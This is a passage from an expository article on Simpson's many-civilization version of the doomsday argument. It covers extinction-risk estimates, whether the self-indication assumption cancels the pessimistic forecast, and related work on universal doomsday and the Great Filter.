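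Simpson does not calculate a forecast for observer-moments, but a rough one is possible. Dividing the births in each period by the birth rate gives the total years of life lived in it. For example, 46 billion births at 80 per 1,000 people a year imply 575 billion years of life between 8000 BCE and 1 CE. The Population Reference Bureau's figures add up to about 2 trillion years of human life so far, and the 8.2 billion people now alive add 8.2 billion more each year. The same formula then gives a median of only about 250 years and a starting risk of 0.4% a year, nearly triple the 0.14% that Simpson's inputs gave for births. The risk is higher because most people in the past died young, so their lives contribute fewer moments. Counting observer-moments also means that longer lives would no longer delay the predicted extinction.

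The doomsday argument makes settling the galaxy unlikely however one counts, as Gott (1993) had already concluded in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. Simpson calls it "a science fiction writer's dream". His formula gives a future with more than a quadrillion births a chance of about one in 10,000.

Simpson thinks the argument counts less against settlements on Mars and the Moon. If they produce fewer than 100 billion people, they would at most double the human total, so the argument gives little reason to revise one's prior opinion of them. Simpson says that this limit allows an average population of around 10,000 for as long as the Sun keeps shining normally, but the figure looks too high. The cosmologist Martin Rees says the Sun will destroy whatever is left on the Earth in 6 billion years. One hundred billion births over that time is about 17 a year,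 which would sustain only some 1,300 people with 80-year lives, and a population of 10,000 would require people to live for 600 years.

### Comparison with other estimates

Simpson describes his 13% as only slightly more optimistic than two earlier estimates of the risk by 2100. He attributes the first, a 50% probability of human extinction, to Rees's 2003 book *Our Final Century*, but Rees was writing about civilization. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes him as giving "our present civilisation on earth" even odds at best of surviving the century. Rees said in an interview for Vision's *Our Fragile Future* that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought human extinction unlikely.

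The second estimate, which does concern extinction, comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). They asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses, and the median answer for extinction before 2100 was 19%. Simpson reports the number correctly but doesn't mention how informal the survey was. Sandberg and Bostrom left out people who did not answer, although some may have meant zero, and they advised readers to treat the results skeptically.

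Simpson's calculation also differs from the survey in using no information about particular dangers. The survey participants assigned probabilities to specific ones, including 5% each to superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons. Someone who trusted the survey and accepted the doomsday argument would treat the survey's 19% as a prior and revise it upward, so the similarity of the two numbers does not confirm either one.

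Simpson also compares his median of 700 years with a figure of about 400 years that the writer Michael Shermer derived from the lifespans of past civilizations. That figure has the same problem as Rees's, because those civilizations ended without humans going extinct.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, cite Simpson's paper for a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. Multiplying 0.2% a year by 100 years gives 20%, but his formula gives 12% for a full century, or 14% when averaged over r. Beard and colleagues rate doomsday arguments and similar methods "Very Low" for rigor, for handling uncertainty and for usefulness to policymakers. They still see a role for such arguments in choosing a prior, which researchers would then update with evidence about actual dangers.

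## Whether the result survives the self-indication assumption

Leslie rejected SIA, whereas Simpson offers to accept it and keep the pessimistic forecast. The usual argument that SIA cancels the doomsday argument treats humanity as the only civilization, so favoring a larger total number of observers means favoring a longer human future. If there are many civilizations, any total, N_t, can come from a few huge ones or a great many small ones. Simpson considers these equally likely, but the many small ones are far more likely to produce a birth rank like ours. Even someone certain that the universe was full of observers would therefore have no reason to think their own civilization was large.

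### Equal totals or equal numbers of civilizations

Simpson's one-line proof uses his general rule for the size of our civilization, which divides by the mean size μ and does not contain N_t, the total number of observers. Averaging over the possible values of N_t therefore leaves the rule unchanged. This works only if π(G), the prior for how civilization sizes vary, is the same for every N_t. Learning N_t must not change our beliefs about whether civilizations are large or small.

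One could just as easily suppose that K, the number of civilizations, tells us nothing about their sizes. These two assumptions usually conflict, because N_t = Kμ. If K stays the same, larger civilizations mean a larger total. SIA multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by N_t, so for N ≥ r the weights are:

SSA: π(G) × p(N | G)/μ

SIA: N_t × π(G) × p(N | G)/μ = K × π(G) × p(N | G)

If N_t is independent of the sizes, it averages out to the same factor for every G, and the 1/μ remains. If K is independent of them instead, it averages out and the 1/μ disappears. Our birth rank then only rules out sizes below r, as in the usual cancellation.

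For example, suppose that either every civilization has 200 billion people or every civilization has 200 trillion, with even prior odds. Neal shows that under SSA and SIA together, the odds between two such hypotheses depend only on how many observers with all our data each one contains. Each civilization has exactly one person with our birth rank, so we only need to count civilizations. If the total population is 200 quadrillion either way, there are a million small civilizations or a thousand large ones, which gives odds of 1000 to 1 in favor of small civilizations. If there are a thousand civilizations either way, the odds are even. Under SSA alone, the odds depend on the fraction of observers who have our rank, which is always 1000 times higher if civilizations are small.

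| Odds of small to large civilizations | SSA | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Same total number of observers | 1000 to 1 | 1000 to 1 |
| Same number of civilizations | 1000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The choice makes a large difference to the forecast. With Simpson's own priors, SIA and an independent K, the integral that gave 1/N² loses its factor of 1/μ and becomes:

∫ [α N_m^α / N^(α+1)] × [1/N_m] dN_m = 1/N

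Like Gott's prior, this version needs an upper limit. If the limit is 10²⁰ people, the risk of extinction by 2100 falls from 10.5% to about 0.5%. In an intermediate case, where the expected number of civilizations falls in proportion to the square root of their mean size, the risk is about 5%. These figures follow from Simpson's equations, but nobody seems to have published them as a reply to him.

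### Which assumption suits civilizations

In one of Simpson's urn examples, the total is fixed at a million balls and the question is how many urns they came from, which makes equal totals seem natural. The total number of people isn't fixed in this way, because civilizations begin first and grow or fail later. The number that begin depends on stars, planets and evolution, while their final size depends on later events such as wars and pandemics. Suppose those later dangers turned out to be mild, so that civilizations typically reached 200 trillion people instead of 200 billion. Equal totals would then require that only a thousandth as many civilizations had begun, for no apparent reason.

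The assumption would make more sense if something limited the total number of observers. Simpson points out that thinking uses energy and that any region of the universe has a finite supply of usable energy. He concludes that no single civilization can produce infinitely many observers. The same point could support the idea that civilizations share a limited supply of energy, so that the larger they are, the fewer there can be.

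Such limits matter a great deal if both K and μ have scale-invariant priors. N_t then has a scale-invariant prior too, and without an upper limit the two independence assumptions are the same. SIA favors hypotheses close to the limit, so a limit on the total number of observers leads to Simpson's answer, while a limit on the number of civilizations leads to the cancellation.

For civilizations of the sizes in the example, the energy limit looks too high to matter. If 200 trillion people each lived for 80 years and used 100 watts, roughly what a human body needs, they would consume less energy than the Sun gives off in one second. Suitable planets, whose number limits K, would run out much sooner. Equal totals seem more plausible for civilizations that spread across galaxies and occupy planets where others might have begun.

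### The two errors Simpson finds in the cancellation

Simpson also argues that the standard cancellation contains two errors. The first is that it fails to exclude totals smaller than our birth rank, an exclusion he calls "the single most important mechanism underpinning the Doomsday Argument". But earlier critics did make this exclusion. Olum's version for lifetimes excludes any lifetime shorter than the age already reached, and Neal writes out the same step for births. The exclusion also cannot produce the doomsday shift, because it raises the probability of every remaining total by the same factor and so leaves the odds between 200 billion and 200 trillion unchanged.

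The exclusion does matter if the prior is already pessimistic. Suppose we knew that civilization sizes followed a Pareto distribution with an index just above 1. About half of the civilizations that reached 100 billion births would then end before 200 billion, and the risk by 2100 would be close to 10.5% even under SIA. But we would need evidence about other civilizations to know this, and we have none.

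The second supposed error concerns the scale-invariant prior, 1/N. SIA multiplies it by N, which makes every total up to the limit equally likely. If the limit is 10¹⁰⁰, one should be 99% sure that the total lies between 10⁹⁸ and 10¹⁰⁰. Simpson calls this pathological and says that so strong a prior leaves the data little influence. But the 99% figure doesn't yet take one's birth rank into account. Doing so divides by N again, which lowers the probability of that range to about 2%.

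Simpson's solution is to let the number of groups vary as well as their size. The same problem then arises for N_t, because under SIA a scale-invariant prior on N_t also concentrates near its upper limit. He is right that an arbitrary limit affects the forecast. Raising the limit from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ would reduce the risk by 2100 from 0.5% to 0.05%. But the cancellation does not depend on this prior, and it also holds in Olum's example with only two possible futures.

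### Universal doomsday

Three earlier papers combined the doomsday argument with many civilizations, and Simpson cites none of them. In the first, *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) start from the theory of cosmic inflation, which implies an infinite universe with civilizations of every possible kind. They argue that in such a universe our birth rank gives us no special information about our own civilization. If we knew what fraction of civilizations lasted a long time, that fraction would be our chance of lasting that long. But we don't know it, and our low birth rank suggests that it is small.

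Knobe and colleagues call this the universal doomsday argument. It supports giving more credence to dangers that all civilizations share, but not to local bad luck. For example, we should become more confident that planetary systems like ours tend to have many asteroids, but not that one particular asteroid is heading for the Earth. The same applies to Simpson's calculation. Knobe and colleagues disagree with him about SIA. They say that SIA "cancels all forms of doomsday argument", though they set it aside as controversial.

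Four years before Simpson, Gerig (2012) claimed that the argument in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* was immune to this objection. Gerig imagines that God creates people in numbered rooms, either ten to a civilization or a million, and that you find yourself in room 7. The scenario also includes a vast but finite pool of possible people, and so many civilizations that nearly everyone in the pool exists somewhere. Your existence is then almost certain whether civilizations are small or large, so it cannot favor large ones. Your room number still favors small ones by 100,000 to 1.

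Gerig's version of SIA asks whether each possible person exists at all, while SIA as most authors define it counts every observer, including duplicates. Since the number of civilizations is the same in both cases, ordinary SIA would give even odds. Gerig also concedes in a footnote that the argument fails if the people who exist are always far fewer than the people who might have existed.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, worked out the numbers without SIA. In their main model, long-lived civilizations are R times as populous as short-lived ones, and every value for the fraction that are long-lived is equally likely beforehand. Our prior chance of long-term survival is therefore 50%. After taking our birth rank into account, it becomes:

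P(long-lived | our rank) = 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1)

If R is one million, this is about 7%. The traditional argument, starting from the same 50%, would give about one in a million. The universal version is milder because it allows for universes that contain both kinds of civilization. Observers in our position are only five times rarer if half of all civilizations are long-lived than if a tenth are. More threats make the outlook worse. With two independent threats and a uniform prior for the fraction that survive each one, the chance of long-term survival falls from 25% to about 1%.

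Three years before Simpson's paper, Gerig and colleagues published an appendix that allows civilizations of any size and divides the prior probability of each scenario by its average number of observers per civilization. This is Simpson's factor of 1/μ. They say that SIA would cancel the argument completely, though they disagree among themselves about whether to accept SIA. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about SIA from the same formula because Gerig and colleagues treat the number of civilizations as a common factor that drops out, while Simpson treats the total number of observers that way.

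Simpson's result might survive SIA if the universe is infinite. If there are infinitely many observers on every hypothesis, one could argue that SIA favors none of them, which would leave the 1/μ in place. Simpson considers infinite totals and sees no clear effect on his result. But Knobe and colleagues make sense of frequencies in an infinite universe by counting within larger and larger spheres. To apply SIA to such a sphere, one again has to decide whether it contains the same number of civilizations on each hypothesis or the same number of observers.

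### Lottery numbers and volunteers

Simpson also argues that one's own existence is not evidence of a large population. If all you know about Britain's National Lottery is that it once drew the numbers 6, 17, 24, 29, 33 and 36, it would be a mistake to conclude that there have probably been many draws. This combination is one of about 14 million, so it is more likely to have come up if there have been many draws, but someone picked it out after the event, and any other result would have served as well. It would be evidence of many draws if you had chosen it in advance and then learned that it had come up.

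Simpson is arguing against Neal, who proposes that we take into account everything we remember, and so treat the existence of someone with exactly our memories as evidence. This gives the same answers as SSA and SIA together, unless the universe is so large that it probably contains duplicates of us. But Neal had already discussed a similar example and agrees with Simpson about it. An experiment has between 1 and 20 participants, with each number equally likely. You take part, toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you considered only that somebody got this sequence, the probability of 20 participants would rise from 5% to 6.9%. Neal rejects this reasoning because you were bound to get some sequence. He thinks the relevant evidence is that the experimenters recruited you, which was more likely if they needed many people, and this raises the probability to 9.5%.

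The disagreement is therefore about whether existing is like being recruited, which Olum's two laboratory experiments were designed to test. Someone who shows you old lottery numbers will have some to show however many draws there have been, which resembles the experiment in which you are guaranteed a place. Someone who chose the numbers beforehand is like a volunteer in a large pool, who might not have been picked. Simpson accepts that the second kind of case provides evidence, so his example counts against SIA only if our existence is like the first.

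One might object that your own existence can't be evidence, because nobody can observe their own nonexistence. Olum replies that a volunteer sitting in a numbered room also knows that the experimenter must have picked them, yet being picked is still evidence. He also considers a case in which God creates ten billion people if a coin lands tails and a known, smaller number if it lands heads. Under SIA, your probability for heads falls smoothly toward zero as the smaller number shrinks. Without SIA, it stays at 1/2 all the way down to one person, then drops to zero when heads would create nobody, which Olum finds odd.

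If the lottery argument succeeded, Simpson would not need to show that his result is compatible with SIA. Under SSA alone, 1/μ remains whether one holds K or N_t fixed.

### Whether to accept SIA

Bostrom and Ćirković strengthen the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment to answer Olum's suggestion that we should give less credence to theories of larger universes. In the new version, two theories agree about the size of the universe, but one implies a trillion times as many observers per unit of volume. The philosopher bets $10,000 to $1,000 on the more populous theory and loses when an experiment favors the other. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but the philosopher still thinks the theory it favored has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and happily makes the same bet again.

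A penalty on the size of the universe does not help here. Penalizing theories for the number of observers instead would cancel SIA's factor of N_t and bring back the doomsday argument. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* examines several arguments for SIA and finds them all flawed or inconclusive.

Adelstein replies that nobody should be completely certain of SIA, so even a philosopher who accepts it should take experiments seriously. He also argues that rejecting SIA is just as presumptuous. If archaeologists found strong evidence that quadrillions of people like us had lived in prehistory, someone relying on SSA would have to say they were probably wrong, because we would then have been born surprisingly late. SIA can support the view that something in the past led to a large population, but Adelstein sees this as ordinary reasoning from present evidence to its causes.

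His objection to rejecting SIA uses the example of a bomb that explodes only if a random number is 47. This objection is less of a problem for Simpson than for Leslie. If observers on other planets vastly outnumber the people whose lives depend on the bomb, an explosion would hardly change the proportion of observers with a birth rank like ours. Someone who rejected SIA could then keep the chance of a 47 at about one in 50. The strange prediction would return if a single random number decided the fate of every civilization.

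Accepting SIA does not remove every reason for pessimism. In *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument*, Katja Grace distinguishes two ways hypotheses can differ. If they differ only in how many people come after us, SIA exactly cancels the doomsday shift. If they differ in how many people are in our position, SSA favors the hypothesis with more of them, and SIA favors it even more strongly. Simpson's hypotheses differ in the second way, because when total populations are equal, smaller civilizations mean more civilizations, and so more people with our birth rank.

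Grace applies SIA to the Great Filter, which is whatever prevents nearly all lifeless planets from producing civilizations that spread across their galaxies. If the main obstacle is an early step, such as the origin of complex cells, few civilizations reach our stage. If it comes later, many reach our stage and then fail. SIA favors the later obstacle because more people would then be in our position. Adelstein accepts this step but doubts that it means we are doomed. In an infinite universe, for example, the number of people might be the same either way. Grace's argument also relies on the apparent absence of galactic civilizations, which Simpson's calculation does not use, and it does not give a yearly risk of extinction.
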